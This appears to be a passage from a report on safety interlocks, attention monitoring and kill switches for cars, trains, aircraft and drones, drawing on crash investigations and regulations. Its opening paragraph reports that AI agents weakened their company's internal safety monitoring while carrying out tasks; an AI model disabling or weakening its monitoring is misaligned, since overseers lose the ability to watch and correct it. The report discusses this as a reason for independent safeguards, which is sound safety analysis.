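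Software faults and intruders in the main computer also can't change a separate circuit, as long as it has no data connection that would let them. The same separation could help prevent capable AI agents from interfering with safety controls, since OpenAI's agents have weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

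Finally, people can inspect a simple circuit and test nearly everything it does. After the Therac-25 accidents, an outside consultant examined the machine's code and found no faulty paths in the functions that controlled the beam's spread and energy. But the code was too complex for the inspection to give much confidence in those functions, so AECL added interlocks for spread and energy that did not depend on the computer.

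### The case against

Simple hardware can compare a speed, a distance or a voltage with a fixed limit, but it can't tell whether a driver is paying attention or whether an obstacle is in the next lane. Leveson and Turner note that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the software's requirements rather than in its code. Hardware built to a wrong requirement, such as BlueCruise's rule for judging a driver's glances, would fail in the same way as software.

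Mistakes in hardware are also hard to correct. Waymo could change how its robotaxis behaved around school buses with a software update, but a circuit with the wrong limit built in would have to be replaced in every car. There were only 11 Therac-25 machines, but AECL did not expect to finish its hardware changes to them until mid-1989, three years after the deaths in Tyler.

The most serious objection to interlocks is that they can cause dangerous stops. A circuit that stops the car whenever it loses power will sometimes stop it because of a loose connector. If each car has one false stop per 10,000 hours, a fleet of 3,000 cars driving ten hours a day will have three false stops every day, some of them on fast roads. Adding a second channel that can also stop the car makes it less likely that the car will fail to stop when it should, but doubles the false stops. Designers can use three channels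 and stop the car only when two agree, but this costs more and adds parts to maintain.

People also learn to ignore a device that often stops without cause. A therapist at one Therac-25 clinic reported that the machine showed about 40 low-dose warnings on some days. Operators got used to pressing the key that resumed treatment, and the operator in Tyler pressed it when the warning was real.

These objections are much weaker against an interlock that only prevents a vehicle from starting. A false alarm in a parked car or a drone on the ground delays a trip but does not strand anyone in a motorway lane or make a drone crash.

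## Devices that check for an attentive driver or pilot

To stop a vehicle when its supervisor is missing, a circuit needs a signal that depends on the supervisor. Engineers have tried several, and some reveal much more about the supervisor than others. A seat switch shows that something heavy is on the seat, a button pressed on request shows that somebody is awake enough to press it, and a camera can estimate where a person is looking.

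| Device and example | Signal | First warning | If the person doesn't respond | Hardware and software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat and belt switches, UN Regulation No. 157 | Occupied seat, fastened belt | Seat empty for over 1 second, or belt undone | Car begins to stop itself | Hardware switches, software response |
| Dead-man's pedal, trains | Steady foot pressure | Often none | Emergency brake | Can be all hardware |
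| Vigilance pedal, German trains | Pedal lifted and pressed again | Light after 30 seconds, horn 2.5 seconds later | Emergency brake after another 2.5 seconds | A simple timer is enough |
| Steering torque, BlueCruise in hands-on mode | Slight twist of the wheel | 15 seconds without a twist | Escalating alerts | Hardware sensor, software judgement |
| Camera, BlueCruise in 2022 cars | Direction of eyes and head | 5 seconds looking away | Escalating alerts, then braking to 6 mph or a stop | Hardware camera, software judgement |

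### Seats, belts and pedals

On a ride-on lawnmower, a seat switch can cut the engine as soon as the operator gets off. In a car, the seat and belt switches send signals to software instead, because cutting the power at 70 miles per hour would create a new danger. The switches are good evidence that somebody is in the seat, but they don't detect when a driver falls asleep or passes out, because the driver is still seated and belted in.

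Railways have long required drivers to do something continuously. The classic dead-man's pedal is a fail-safe hardware interlock that needs no computer. The driver's foot holds a valve closed, and if the foot comes off, air escapes from the brake pipe and the brakes come on.

On 31 January 2003, the driver of a passenger train near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack. His train had a dead-man's pedal, but the weight of his legs held it down. The train entered a curve at about 117 km/h, where the limit was 60 km/h, and overturned. Seven people died, including the driver. A guard at the back of the train could have applied the emergency brake but did not.

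This could happen even with a working pedal, because the design relied on an incapacitated driver's foot coming off it, and this driver's foot stayed on. Any device that relies on a signal an unconscious body can produce has the same weakness.

### Buttons that need an answer

A vigilance device requires the driver to operate a control at regular intervals. On German trains, the driver holds a pedal down but must release it and press it again at least every 30 seconds, which an incapacitated driver slumped over the pedal can't do. New South Wales fitted vigilance devices to its trains after the Waterfall rail accident.

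American rules for locomotives set the time between checks, in seconds, at about 2,400 divided by the speed in miles per hour. The interval is 40 seconds at 60 miles per hour and 60 seconds at 40, so the train travels two-thirds of a mile between checks at either speed. Moving the throttle or the brake also restarts the timer, so the device seldom interrupts a busy driver.

A driver with nothing else to do would press the button every 40 seconds, or 720 times in an eight-hour shift. People can do something that familiar with very little thought, perhaps even when half asleep.

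The method also suits trains much better than cars. A car at 70 miles per hour covers about 1,250 metres in 40 seconds. To keep the distance between checks below 100 metres, the driver would have to press a button every three seconds, and few people would tolerate that. The checks might also distract the driver from the road.

Another dead-man's device that relied on steady pressure failed in November 2016, when a tram in Croydon, south London, took a bend at about 73 kilometres per hour, where the limit was 20. The tram overturned and seven passengers died. Investigators concluded that the driver had probably lost awareness, perhaps in a brief sleep, but the device did not stop the tram. The operator later installed a camera system that detects closed eyes and vibrates the driver's seat.

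### When a pilot stops responding

In August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 failed to pressurise as it climbed from Cyprus. The pilots passed out from lack of oxygen, and the autopilot kept the aircraft flying until it ran out of fuel. All 121 people aboard died.

Some light aircraft now check for signs that a lack of oxygen has incapacitated the pilot. If the pilot has not touched the avionics for a while at high altitude, the system displays a message that the pilot must acknowledge. If the pilot doesn't respond, the autopilot descends to breathable air, where the pilot may recover. A false alarm does little harm, because a conscious pilot can cancel the descent.

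Garmin's Autoland can land an aircraft without the pilot. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically when its checks indicate that the pilot is not in control. The software picks an airport, taking account of weather, fuel and runway length, then broadcasts the plan by radio, lands and stops the aircraft.

Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The low pressure triggered the system automatically, and it landed the aircraft safely near Denver after reporting by radio that the pilot was incapacitated. According to the operator, both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, and had chosen to let the system continue. Autoland had wrongly inferred the crew's condition from the cabin pressure, but landing was still a reasonable response to the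 loss of pressure.

### Hands on the wheel

Many Level 2 cars check for the driver's hands. A torque sensor measures the slight twist a hand gives the steering wheel, and software starts a warning if it detects no twist for a set time. A touch sensor in the rim detects a hand electrically, so the driver doesn't have to twist the wheel. Neither sensor can detect where the driver is looking.

A torque sensor can also fail to detect hands on the wheel, because a relaxed hand on a straight road may hardly twist it. In the insurers' month-long experiment with Tesla's Autopilot, about half of the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel.

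NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes what happened when Autopilot's checks were too weak. The agency reviewed 956 crashes, up to August 2023, in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. Investigators could estimate for 109 of these crashes how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver:

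| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 |

In more than half of the crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react, twice the 2.5 seconds that an attentive driver might need to start braking. In 82% of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. The drivers crashed even though they had satisfied Tesla's attention checks.

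A list of crashes cannot show how much Autopilot changed the risk, because it leaves out every driver who looked up and braked in time. But it is strong evidence that inattentive drivers could pass the checks.

NHTSA also found 55 crashes in which the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident. Turning the wheel hard enough cancelled the steering but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. In 43 of these cases, the car crashed within five seconds. NHTSA doesn't report how many of these drivers were answering a reminder. But the design was awkward, because drivers had to turn the wheel slightly to prove they were there, without turning it hard enough to switch off the automatic steering.

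### The Autopilot recall

Tesla recalled just over two million cars on 12 December 2023, covering every model it had built with Autopilot. It sent them a software update with five changes, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists:

- An optional setting starts Autopilot with one pull of a lever. With this setting, a driver who overrides the steering also cancels the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably.
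- Attention checks become stricter near traffic lights and stop signs on ordinary roads.
- Monitoring is closer just after the driver switches Autopilot on.
- Drivers lose Autopilot for a week after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether a cabin camera is available.
- On two models, warnings are larger and higher on the screen.

The week's suspension is an interlock on starting Autopilot, and the driver can still use the car without it.

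NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 after concluding that Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. On 25 April, it opened a review of whether the recall had solved the problem. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) records 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal crashes of the kind that prompted the recall.

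When NHTSA's testers covered the cabin camera, they could not find any difference between updated and older cars in when the warnings began. They also found that a driver could turn the single-pull setting on or off while driving. The agency noted that Tesla had changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring after switching it on.

The 20 crashes don't prove that the update failed, because nobody has published the miles driven with and without it. NHTSA asked Tesla for those figures in May 2024 but doesn't appear to have announced a result of the review.

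By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars (98.8%) had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). But Tesla could loosen the checks with another update, so a regulator has to keep testing the cars.

### What a camera can measure

A driver monitoring camera films the driver's face, often with infrared light so that it works at night. Software finds the head and eyes, estimates the direction of gaze and assigns it to a zone, such as the windscreen or the centre screen. The 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E counted drivers as attentive only when their gaze was in the windscreen zone.

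If the driver looked elsewhere for five seconds, BlueCruise gave a visual warning, usually with a chime. If the driver was looking at the instrument panel, the chime came three seconds later. The system then added a continuous sound and a warning the driver could feel. If the driver still did not look up, the car braked to about 6 miles per hour, or to a complete stop if it could not detect the lane markings.

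Where a driver is looking is more direct evidence of attention than a twist of the wheel, but a person can look at a road without taking it in. The camera system in these Fords was also not designed to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate feature used the driver's steering to detect drowsiness, so it could not work while the car was steering itself.

Sleep is also hard to detect without many false alarms, because it is rare. Suppose a driver falls asleep on one trip in 1,000, and a camera catches 99% of these cases but gives a false alarm on 1% of the other trips. In 1,000 trips, the camera will give about one true alarm and ten false ones. That ratio may be acceptable for a chime, but much less so for an interlock that stops the car.

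### The two BlueCruise crashes

Eight days after the crash in San Antonio that killed the driver of a stationary Honda, another Mach-E running BlueCruise hit stopped cars in Philadelphia. At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, it was travelling at 72.4 miles per hour through a motorway work zone with a limit of 45. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Hyundai, and the drivers of both stopped cars died. In both crashes, neither the Mach-E's driver nor its automation braked or steered away.

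Both cars depended almost entirely on their drivers at that moment. Above 65 miles per hour, Ford's cruise control did not slow for a vehicle that its sensors had never registered as moving. Ford designed it this way to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges. According to the NTSB, the owner's manual did not specifically mention this limitation. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, could in principle respond at these speeds, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect the system to recognise a stationary vehicle in such conditions.

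In the San Antonio crash, the camera system alerted the driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. He was travelling at 74.7 miles per hour, so the Honda was still about 270 metres ahead at the second alert. A driver who took 2.5 seconds to respond and then braked hard would have needed about 163 metres to stop.

He looked up long enough to clear the alert but did not keep watching the road. In the last five seconds, he looked at the navigation screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and in between at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, a total of one second. (Another passage of the NTSB's report gives the total as no more than 0.4 seconds, which seems to be the length of the longest glance.) Each glance at the road restarted the five-second timer.

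Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, requires more of a camera system before it will award a top rating:

| Test | BlueCruise in the 2022 cars | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | No check | 10 seconds in total within 30 seconds |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
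| Phone held near the line of sight | Not detected | Must detect several positions |

These rules might not have prevented the San Antonio crash. The ten-second count could have set off a warning well before impact or not at all, depending on where the driver looked in the seconds that the car did not record in detail. He had also already received one warning in time to stop.

Koopman argues that an alert should also make the car drive more cautiously until the driver is paying attention again. BlueCruise braked only if the driver did not look up at all. If the second alert had slowed the car to below 65 miles per hour until the driver had watched the road for several seconds, the crash would have been less severe. At that speed, the cruise control could also have responded to a stopped vehicle, though its sensors might still have missed the Honda in the dark.

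The camera system recorded the Philadelphia driver looking towards the windscreen for the last five seconds before impact. But a picture taken two seconds before it shows her holding a rectangular object, and the NTSB concluded that she was probably using a phone. Investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car and had him look at a phone in line with the road. The software consistently classified him as looking through the windscreen.

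She was also impaired by alcohol, and cannabis may have made this worse. Using her phone or driving drunk might have been enough on its own to cause a crash, and the camera system could not detect either.

Drivers of these Fords could use BlueCruise with automatic emergency braking switched off. This did not cause either crash, because both drivers had left the braking on, but switching it off would remove a backup when a driver was most likely to need it.

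### Recommendations and Ford's reply

NTSB (2026) made six new recommendations in letters sent on 14 April. It asked Ford to:

- warn drivers about short distractions that add up, distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone, and time its alerts to keep eyes off the road as briefly as possible;
- require automatic emergency braking to be on during BlueCruise, and limit speeding more strictly.

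It asked NHTSA to require all new Level 2 cars to have similar driver monitoring, record data about the automation, and notify the manufacturer after a serious crash. In the sixth recommendation, it asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds based on what each system can handle.

The recommendations on attention mainly call for better warnings. The NTSB also repeated an older recommendation to require a real interlock in new cars, which would detect a driver impaired by alcohol and prevent or limit driving. None of these recommendations is binding.

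Ford replied that it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration". Noble reports in *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes* that the company stressed that investigators had found no quality defects or equipment failures, and called alcohol a key factor in the crashes. The claim about alcohol is misleading for the San Antonio crash, where the drunk driver was in the stationary Honda and the NTSB ruled out intoxication of the Ford's driver as a factor.

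BlueCruise has required automatic emergency braking to be on since version 1.4, Noble reports. But the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said both crashes would still have happened with the updated system, according to Shepardson. NHTSA had three investigations of BlueCruise open at the time. In one, which it expanded in January 2025, it found that trouble detecting stationary vehicles at night and at motorway speeds appeared to be a factor in several collisions, IoT World Today reports.

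These crashes don't show that BlueCruise is more dangerous than ordinary driving. Ford's customers had driven one billion miles hands-free by autumn 2026, according to Dnistran's *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. At the average American rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, 12 people would die over that distance, though motorways are safer than the average road. But nobody can be sure how many BlueCruise crashes there have been. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from investigators.

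Levin reports in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* that the next version of Ford's driver-assistance system will handle motorway junctions and merges under the driver's supervision. As the system improves, drivers will have less reason to watch the road, so keeping them attentive will depend more on the camera that monitors them.

### Lockouts and cheating

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published its first ratings of Level 2 safeguards in March 2024. None of the 14 systems was rated good. One was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor, including BlueCruise and Autopilot. To do well, a system has to monitor both eyes and hands, escalate its warnings quickly, slow the car if the driver doesn't respond, and then lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip. Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, also rates these systems,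 and the NTSB notes that the two organisations sometimes disagree about the same car.

There is little direct evidence that lockouts make drivers more attentive. In the Autopilot experiment, drivers learned to answer the first reminder before it escalated, which suggests that people respond to consequences, though they may do just enough to avoid the lockout.

Tesla's records could help show whether suspensions improve drivers' behavior. In its 2024 request, NHTSA asked for the date of every strike and suspension on every car. Comparing drivers before and after a suspension would be misleading, because somebody suspended after an unusually bad week would probably improve anyway. A fairer study, which nobody seems to have published, would compare drivers who just reached the strike limit with drivers who just missed it.

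Some drivers deliberately fool these devices. Companies have sold products made to trick steering-wheel sensors, and in 2018 NHTSA ordered the maker of one, Autopilot Buddy, to stop selling it. Such orders can take a product off the market, but drivers can still improvise. Koopman accepts that no system can prevent all cheating, but argues that manufacturers should guard against the kinds they can foresee.

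Cheating is easier to prevent when a device checks for a physical fact, such as a person in the seat, than when it checks for attention. Using several kinds of switches can make it hard to fake a person in the seat, and a hardware interlock can act on those switches directly. Attention has to be estimated, so the designer must balance the risk of missing inattentive drivers against that of bothering attentive ones.

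No device in use can check a supervisor's judgement. The remote assistant who told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals had answered the car's query, and the pilot who lost the Predator near Nogales was awake and working at the controls, so both would probably have passed a vigilance check.

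## Stopping a vehicle or drone when its supervisor is lost

When the link to a remote supervisor fails, the machine has to detect the loss itself and act without a command.

### Heartbeat timers

The usual device for stopping a machine that has lost its supervisor is a heartbeat timer. The supervisor's station sends a short signal at regular intervals, say ten times a second. A timer on the machine counts down from a set delay, and each signal restarts the count. If the count reaches zero, the machine goes to its safe state. This is the railway principle of stopping on loss of power, applied to a radio link. A dead transmitter, a jammed frequency or a flat battery at the station has the same effect as a command to stop.

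The timer can be simple hardware, such as a small circuit that holds a relay closed while the signals keep arriving. It is harder to make sure the signals show that a supervisor is present and has working controls. If a radio sends them automatically, they show only that the radio works. The consoles that controlled the Predator near Nogales froze repeatedly, and a frozen console with a working radio could keep sending signals. A better station sends them only while the supervisor's controls are responding and the supervisor is holding down a switch or passing an attention check. The signals also need protection against forgery, or an intruder could keep the machine running after its supervisor has gone.

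### How long to wait

Radio links often drop out for a moment. A short delay before stopping makes the machine stop for harmless gaps, but a longer delay lets it travel further unsupervised. The table compares four delays for a car travelling at 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres a second) that brakes hard when the timer runs out and stops 13 metres later. The last column assumes a hypothetical link that drops out ten times an hour for half a second on average, where the chance of a gap longer than *t* seconds is e^(−2*t*).

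| Delay | Car at 30 mph: distance to a standstill | Drone at 15 m/s: distance before it reacts | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 16 m | 3 m | 7 an hour |
| 1 second | 26 m | 15 m | One every 44 minutes |
| 3 seconds | 53 m | 45 m | One every 40 hours |
| 5 seconds | 80 m | 75 m | One every 2,200 hours |

On this link, a fleet of 3,000 cars driving ten hours a day would make about 740 needless stops a day with a three-second delay, and about 14 with a five-second delay. Real links also have long gaps, for example in tunnels, and no reasonable delay would prevent the stops they cause.

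How long a machine should wait before responding to a lost link depends on what it can do without its supervisor. When a remotely driven car loses its link, nobody who can see the current road is steering, so even one second is a long time. A driverless car that only asks for advice can still brake for a pedestrian, so it could safely drive without a link for much longer. A designer can also make the car respond in stages, slowing after half a second and stopping only after three seconds.

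### Where the machine ends up

| Machine | Possible response | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Stop in its lane | Other traffic hits it, or it blocks a tunnel or railway crossing |
| Car | Pull off the road | It needs working sensors and steering, and somewhere to go |
| Drone with rotors | Hover | It may drift, and its battery runs down |
| Drone | Fly home | It may hit something, or not know where it is |
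| Drone | Land where it is | There may be people, water or a road below |
| Drone | Cut the motors | It falls on whatever is below |
| Airliner | Land at an airport | It needs fuel, a runway and time |

A circuit that only applies the brakes could leave a car on a railway crossing. To avoid that, the car has to locate the crossing and keep moving until it is past it, which takes software and at least one working sensor. One compromise is to let a backup controller choose where to stop, and have a hardware timer force a stop only if the backup fails to finish within a set time.

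Robotaxis typically pull over when they can't reach remote staff. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that the companies are assuming a car can get off the road without the help it requested. That objection is fair for a car boxed in by cones or emergency vehicles, but a car that can't interpret a sign half a block ahead can usually still park.

Drones have more options, but most depend on equipment that may have failed along with the link. *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), a report by Britain's air accident investigators, describes a drone that went into manual mode because of a compass and positioning fault. It did not respond to the command to return home and drifted into the roof of a house. The report also mentions a 25-kilogram fixed-wing drone that flew away in Latvia in May 2020 with enough fuel for 90 hours. The authorities closed the airspace around Riga's airport, and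 searchers found the drone in a tree 13 days after it took off.

An airliner can't hover or pull over, and cutting its engines only leaves less time to find a runway. If its pilots stop responding, an interlock can at most hand control to something else that can land it. Garmin's Autoland can take over and land some smaller aircraft.

### Germany's rules for remote driving

Since 1 December 2025, Germany has allowed people to drive cars remotely on public roads, under a regulation that *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, by the law firm CMS, describes as a five-year trial. The regulation, Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), has rules on the remote driver's presence and attention and on the stop command.

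An interlock allows remote driving to begin only when the data links work, the car is in its approved area or on private company premises, the driver has logged in with a personal key, and the station has confirmed that the driver is fit to drive. The driver must also pass an alcohol breath test before the shift.

During the trip, the car must itself detect the loss of any essential link. It must then reach a minimal risk condition, with its hazard lights on, without endangering others. It must do the same if the station can't detect the driver, or if an intruder gets into the radio link. An inattentive driver gets a warning first, and the car stops if the driver doesn't react. Remote driving may not resume until somebody has found and removed the cause.

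The regulation also covers a link that is slow but still working. The camera picture and the driver's command may take no more than 0.2 seconds in total. If they take longer, the station calculates a lower speed at which the car travels no farther during the delay than it would have in 0.2 seconds at its old speed. At 50 km/h with a delay of 0.25 seconds, the new speed is 50 × 0.2 ÷ 0.25, or 40 km/h. If the delay persists, the station repeats the calculation from 40 km/h and gets 32 km/h. The remote driver has to slow the car to each new speed until the link recovers. The top speed is 80 km/h whatever the delay.

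The Bundesministerium für Verkehr's regulation doesn't set the number of seconds after which a silent link counts as lost. If a manufacturer chose three seconds instead of one, a car at 80 km/h would travel another 44 metres with no one in control. The regulation requires an emergency braking system that is functionally distinct from the system that brings the car to its safe state, but it doesn't require separate hardware to stop the car. Each owner must commission an independent study and submit the results three years after registering the car, so the first final reports are unlikely before the end of 2028.

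### The kill switch at Goodwood

On 4 July 2019, an Australian company demonstrated a 95-kilogram drone, the Airspeeder, to about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. The drone was three metres long, a three-quarter-size version of a planned piloted racing aircraft. A public event a little over a mile away had drawn 35,000 people.

The remote pilot used a hand-held transmitter. If its link to the drone failed, the drone levelled itself and kept its motors at their last setting to give the pilot time to regain contact. The only backup was a kill switch. The drone had no satellite positioning, so it could not fly home or detect that it had left the airfield.

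The kill switch had much of the separation that engineers recommend. It had its own battery, circuit board and radio frequency, and it stopped the motors by cutting the power to the flight controller. But the company had wired the relay to leave the power on unless the kill switch actively cut it, so that a fault in the kill switch would not bring down a healthy drone. As a result, a dead kill switch had no visible effect until somebody needed it. The radio signal went only one way, so the crew couldn't see whether the drone was receiving it.

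On the ground, the switch was a bare circuit board hanging from a laptop by its USB cable. A crew member standing next to the pilot had to type a command to stop the drone. The company had told the regulator that every spotter would have a kill switch, but there was only one.

The crew tested the kill switch before take-off and it worked, but they did not test its range. The day before, they had carried the drone's control box around the flying area to check the pilot's link, but not the kill switch. The pilot's transmitter was also running at a hundredth of the power the company had used in Australia.

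About 65 seconds after take-off, the drone levelled off without a command. The pilot told the crew member with the laptop, who tried the kill switch, but it had no effect. The drone climbed for more than four minutes to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. Then its battery ran down, and it fell into a field 40 metres from occupied houses without hurting anyone.

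The AAIB could not establish why the pilot's link failed, though it considered radio interference or a fault on board likely. It is also unclear why the kill switch failed. Its relay and a battery lead were loose after the crash, but the impact could have loosened them, and the switch worked every time once investigators had reattached them. The two failures could have had a common cause, because both systems were in one box. That box had been in another Airspeeder that landed hard the day before, and the crew had moved it to this one without inspecting it in detail.

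In its application to fly, the company had claimed "a huge level of built-in technical redundancy". It rated a radio failure as improbable and listed the kill switch as one of the remedies, but did not consider what would happen if the kill switch failed too. After the accident, the company reported that the crew had not used the switch because the drone was over the crowd, but the chief pilot later told investigators that the crew had tried it.

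### Rewiring it on paper

The AAIB suggests two safer choices. The relay could have cut the power if the kill switch failed, and the loss of the pilot's link could have triggered the switch automatically. With a heartbeat timer added, the design might work like this:

1. The ground unit sends ten signals a second while a crew member holds down a button.
2. The unit on the drone keeps the relay closed while the signals arrive.
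3. After half a second of silence, a spring opens the relay and the motors stop.
4. Half a second without the pilot's signal opens the same relay.

If the USB cable came loose, a battery died or the crew member fainted, the drone would now come down at once. It also couldn't take off with a dead kill switch, so the crew would notice an otherwise hidden fault before flight. The design could still fail if the relay contacts welded together.

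The redesign also saves time. The drone was allowed to fly at up to 11 metres a second and 20 metres high. If it lost power at those limits, it would fall for two seconds and travel 22 metres horizontally. The safety strip beside the display area was 45 metres wide, so the crew had 2.1 seconds to notice the problem, speak and type the command. With the half-second timer, the drone would come down after about 28 metres. But the timer is safe only if something also enforces the speed limit. Video shows that the drone reached 25 metres a second during the display. At that speed and a height of 20 metres, it would have travelled 63 metres even with the timer, past the strip and to within 12 metres of the guests' building.

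The new danger is that a brief radio gap makes the drone fall. If it fell from 20 metres, it would hit the ground with about 18,700 joules of energy. A 5-kilogram object dropped from three metres can kill with about 140 joules. On the hypothetical radio link in the earlier table, a half-second timer would have about a 40% chance of dropping the drone during an eight-minute flight. Anyone with a radio jammer could also bring it down on purpose.

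That is still better than letting a 95-kilogram drone fly away, as long as the runway below is empty and the link is reasonably good. But over a crowd, the redesigned switch could kill people because of a fault that the original drone would have kept flying despite. The crew would have to keep the drone away from people for the whole flight, and the kill switch can't enforce that because it doesn't have the drone's location.

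### Flight termination and parachutes

European rules for riskier drone flights limit where the drone can fly. The operator defines a volume of air for the flight and a buffer on the ground around it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 Containment* (2022) requires that no failure likely to happen in the drone's lifetime take it out of that volume. If a crash beyond the buffer would be much more dangerous, for example because a town is there, no single failure must be able to carry the drone past the buffer. A drone that loses its link may therefore hover or fly home, provided it stays inside the volume.

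If a drone strays, the last resort is a flight termination system, which is separate from the flight controller and forces the flight to end, usually by cutting the motors. In the design that EASA accepts for lower-risk operations, the system has its own receiver, ground unit and frequency band. It may share the drone's power supply, because a drone without power comes down anyway. The pilot must be able to tell when the system isn't available, and the crew must test it before the first flight of the day at each site.

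The Goodwood switch had a separate receiver and frequency, but it would have failed the requirement for a visible warning and might also have failed the tests. The manufacturer must trigger the system at least ten times on a bench and ten times on the drone, then in flight at the greatest distance the operator will use, and must restart all the tests after any failure. EASA assumes only that a system that passes will fail less than once in 100 flight hours, so such a system makes sense only as a backup for a drone that rarely strays.

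Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has similar requirements. Its *COR* requires the process of ending the flight to start as soon as a drone leaves its permitted volume. Besides a termination system, the CAA accepts a tether or a second, independent flight controller that brings the drone down under control. A tether is nearly a pure hardware interlock, since it needs no power, radio or software, but it is impractical for deliveries.

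A parachute, which EASA notes the termination system usually releases, softens the landing but makes it harder to predict where the drone will come down. Suppose a drone is flying at 15 metres a second, 100 metres up. EASA's simple method allows three seconds for the person and the equipment to react, during which the drone covers 45 metres. Without a parachute, and ignoring air resistance, it then falls for 4.5 seconds and travels another 68 metres horizontally, so the buffer has to be 113 metres wide. With a parachute, EASA calculates the drift by multiplying the wind speed by the height, dividing by the descent speed and adding 10%. In a wind of 8 metres a second, a drone descending at 5 metres a second would drift 176 metres. With the 45 metres covered during the reaction time, the buffer grows to 221 metres.

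In return, a 10-kilogram drone would land with about 125 joules of energy from its descent, plus some from the wind, instead of about 9,800. That is a good trade-off over scattered houses, but less obviously so beside a motorway, where the extra drift could put the drone among fast traffic.

Owners can add flight termination equipment to an existing drone. DroneDJ's *Dronavia releases EASA-compliant FTS for DJI M30, M300 drones* (2023) describes units that a French company sells for two popular professional models. CEN's *Aerospace series* lists a draft European standard on ways to terminate a flight. The draft went to its final vote in April 2026.

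### Rockets without a safety officer

A termination system can also trigger itself. For decades, a safety officer monitored each large American rocket launch and could send a radio command to destroy the rocket if it left its safe path. In February 2017, SpaceX launched a rocket from Florida that relied on an onboard unit instead. Such a unit calculates the rocket's position from its own navigation sensors, compares it with limits engineers loaded before launch, and ends the flight if the rocket crosses them.

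The main advantages of stopping a rocket automatically are speed and independence from the radio link. A rocket travelling at two kilometres a second covers five kilometres in the 2.5 seconds that a person might take to react. The decision to stop the flight is also narrow enough for people to make before launch and write down as rules, because it depends on where the rocket is and where the debris would fall.

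A rocket may not stop promptly even if the unit works. When SpaceX's Starship began to tumble on its first full test flight in April 2023, the onboard system fired its explosive charges, but Elon Musk said the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up. Testing the electronics alone would not have revealed this delay.

### Emergency stop buttons

On a factory machine, an emergency stop button either cuts the power at once or brings the machine to a controlled stop before cutting it. The button stays pressed in until somebody resets it. A car at speed needs the controlled stop, because it still has to steer and brake.

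A passenger in a Waymo can press a button on the screen or in the phone app to make the car pull over. The button sends a request to the main software, which then looks for a suitable place to stop, so it would not work if that software had frozen. In Tesla's first robotaxis in Austin, the safety monitor in the front passenger seat had on-screen commands to pull over or stop in the lane.

Germany's remote-driving regulation requires an emergency stop switch for the passengers and another for the remote driver. Either switch makes the car bring itself to a minimal risk condition. The passengers' switch must be protected against accidental use. In most cars that carry passengers, the pedals and steering wheel must not respond to the passengers during remote driving, which seems sensible when a passenger may be drunk or a child.

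Someone outside the car usually has no button to stop it. After the Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and stopped, an external switch might have let a bystander keep it from moving again, though there was very little time. Such a switch would also let a thief trap a passenger or a prankster block a street. Making it work only when the car is stationary would reduce the risk in traffic, but wouldn't prevent either misuse.

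A safety operator in a test truck can press the brake pedal, but once the cab is empty, nobody can reach a button inside it while the truck is moving. Aurora's remote staff can't brake its trucks directly. A police officer who sees something wrong with a driverless truck may have to phone the company, which in California has 30 seconds to answer. A truck going 55 miles per hour travels more than 700 metres in that time.

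## What happened when laws required interlocks

Even when a law requires an interlock in every new car, owners may disconnect the device, and voters may persuade lawmakers to repeal the requirement. Both happened in the United States in 1974, when new cars were required to have an interlock that prevented them from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts.

### The 1974 seat belts

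Few Americans wore seat belts in the early 1970s. In cars built between 1968 and 1971, 9% to 16% of drivers wore only the lap belt and 1% to 6% wore both lap and shoulder belts, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004). From January 1972, carmakers had to fit either automatic protection, such as airbags, or a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if someone in the front seat was unbelted. Nearly all chose the buzzer, which drivers silenced by tying a knot in the belt or leaving it buckled behind them.

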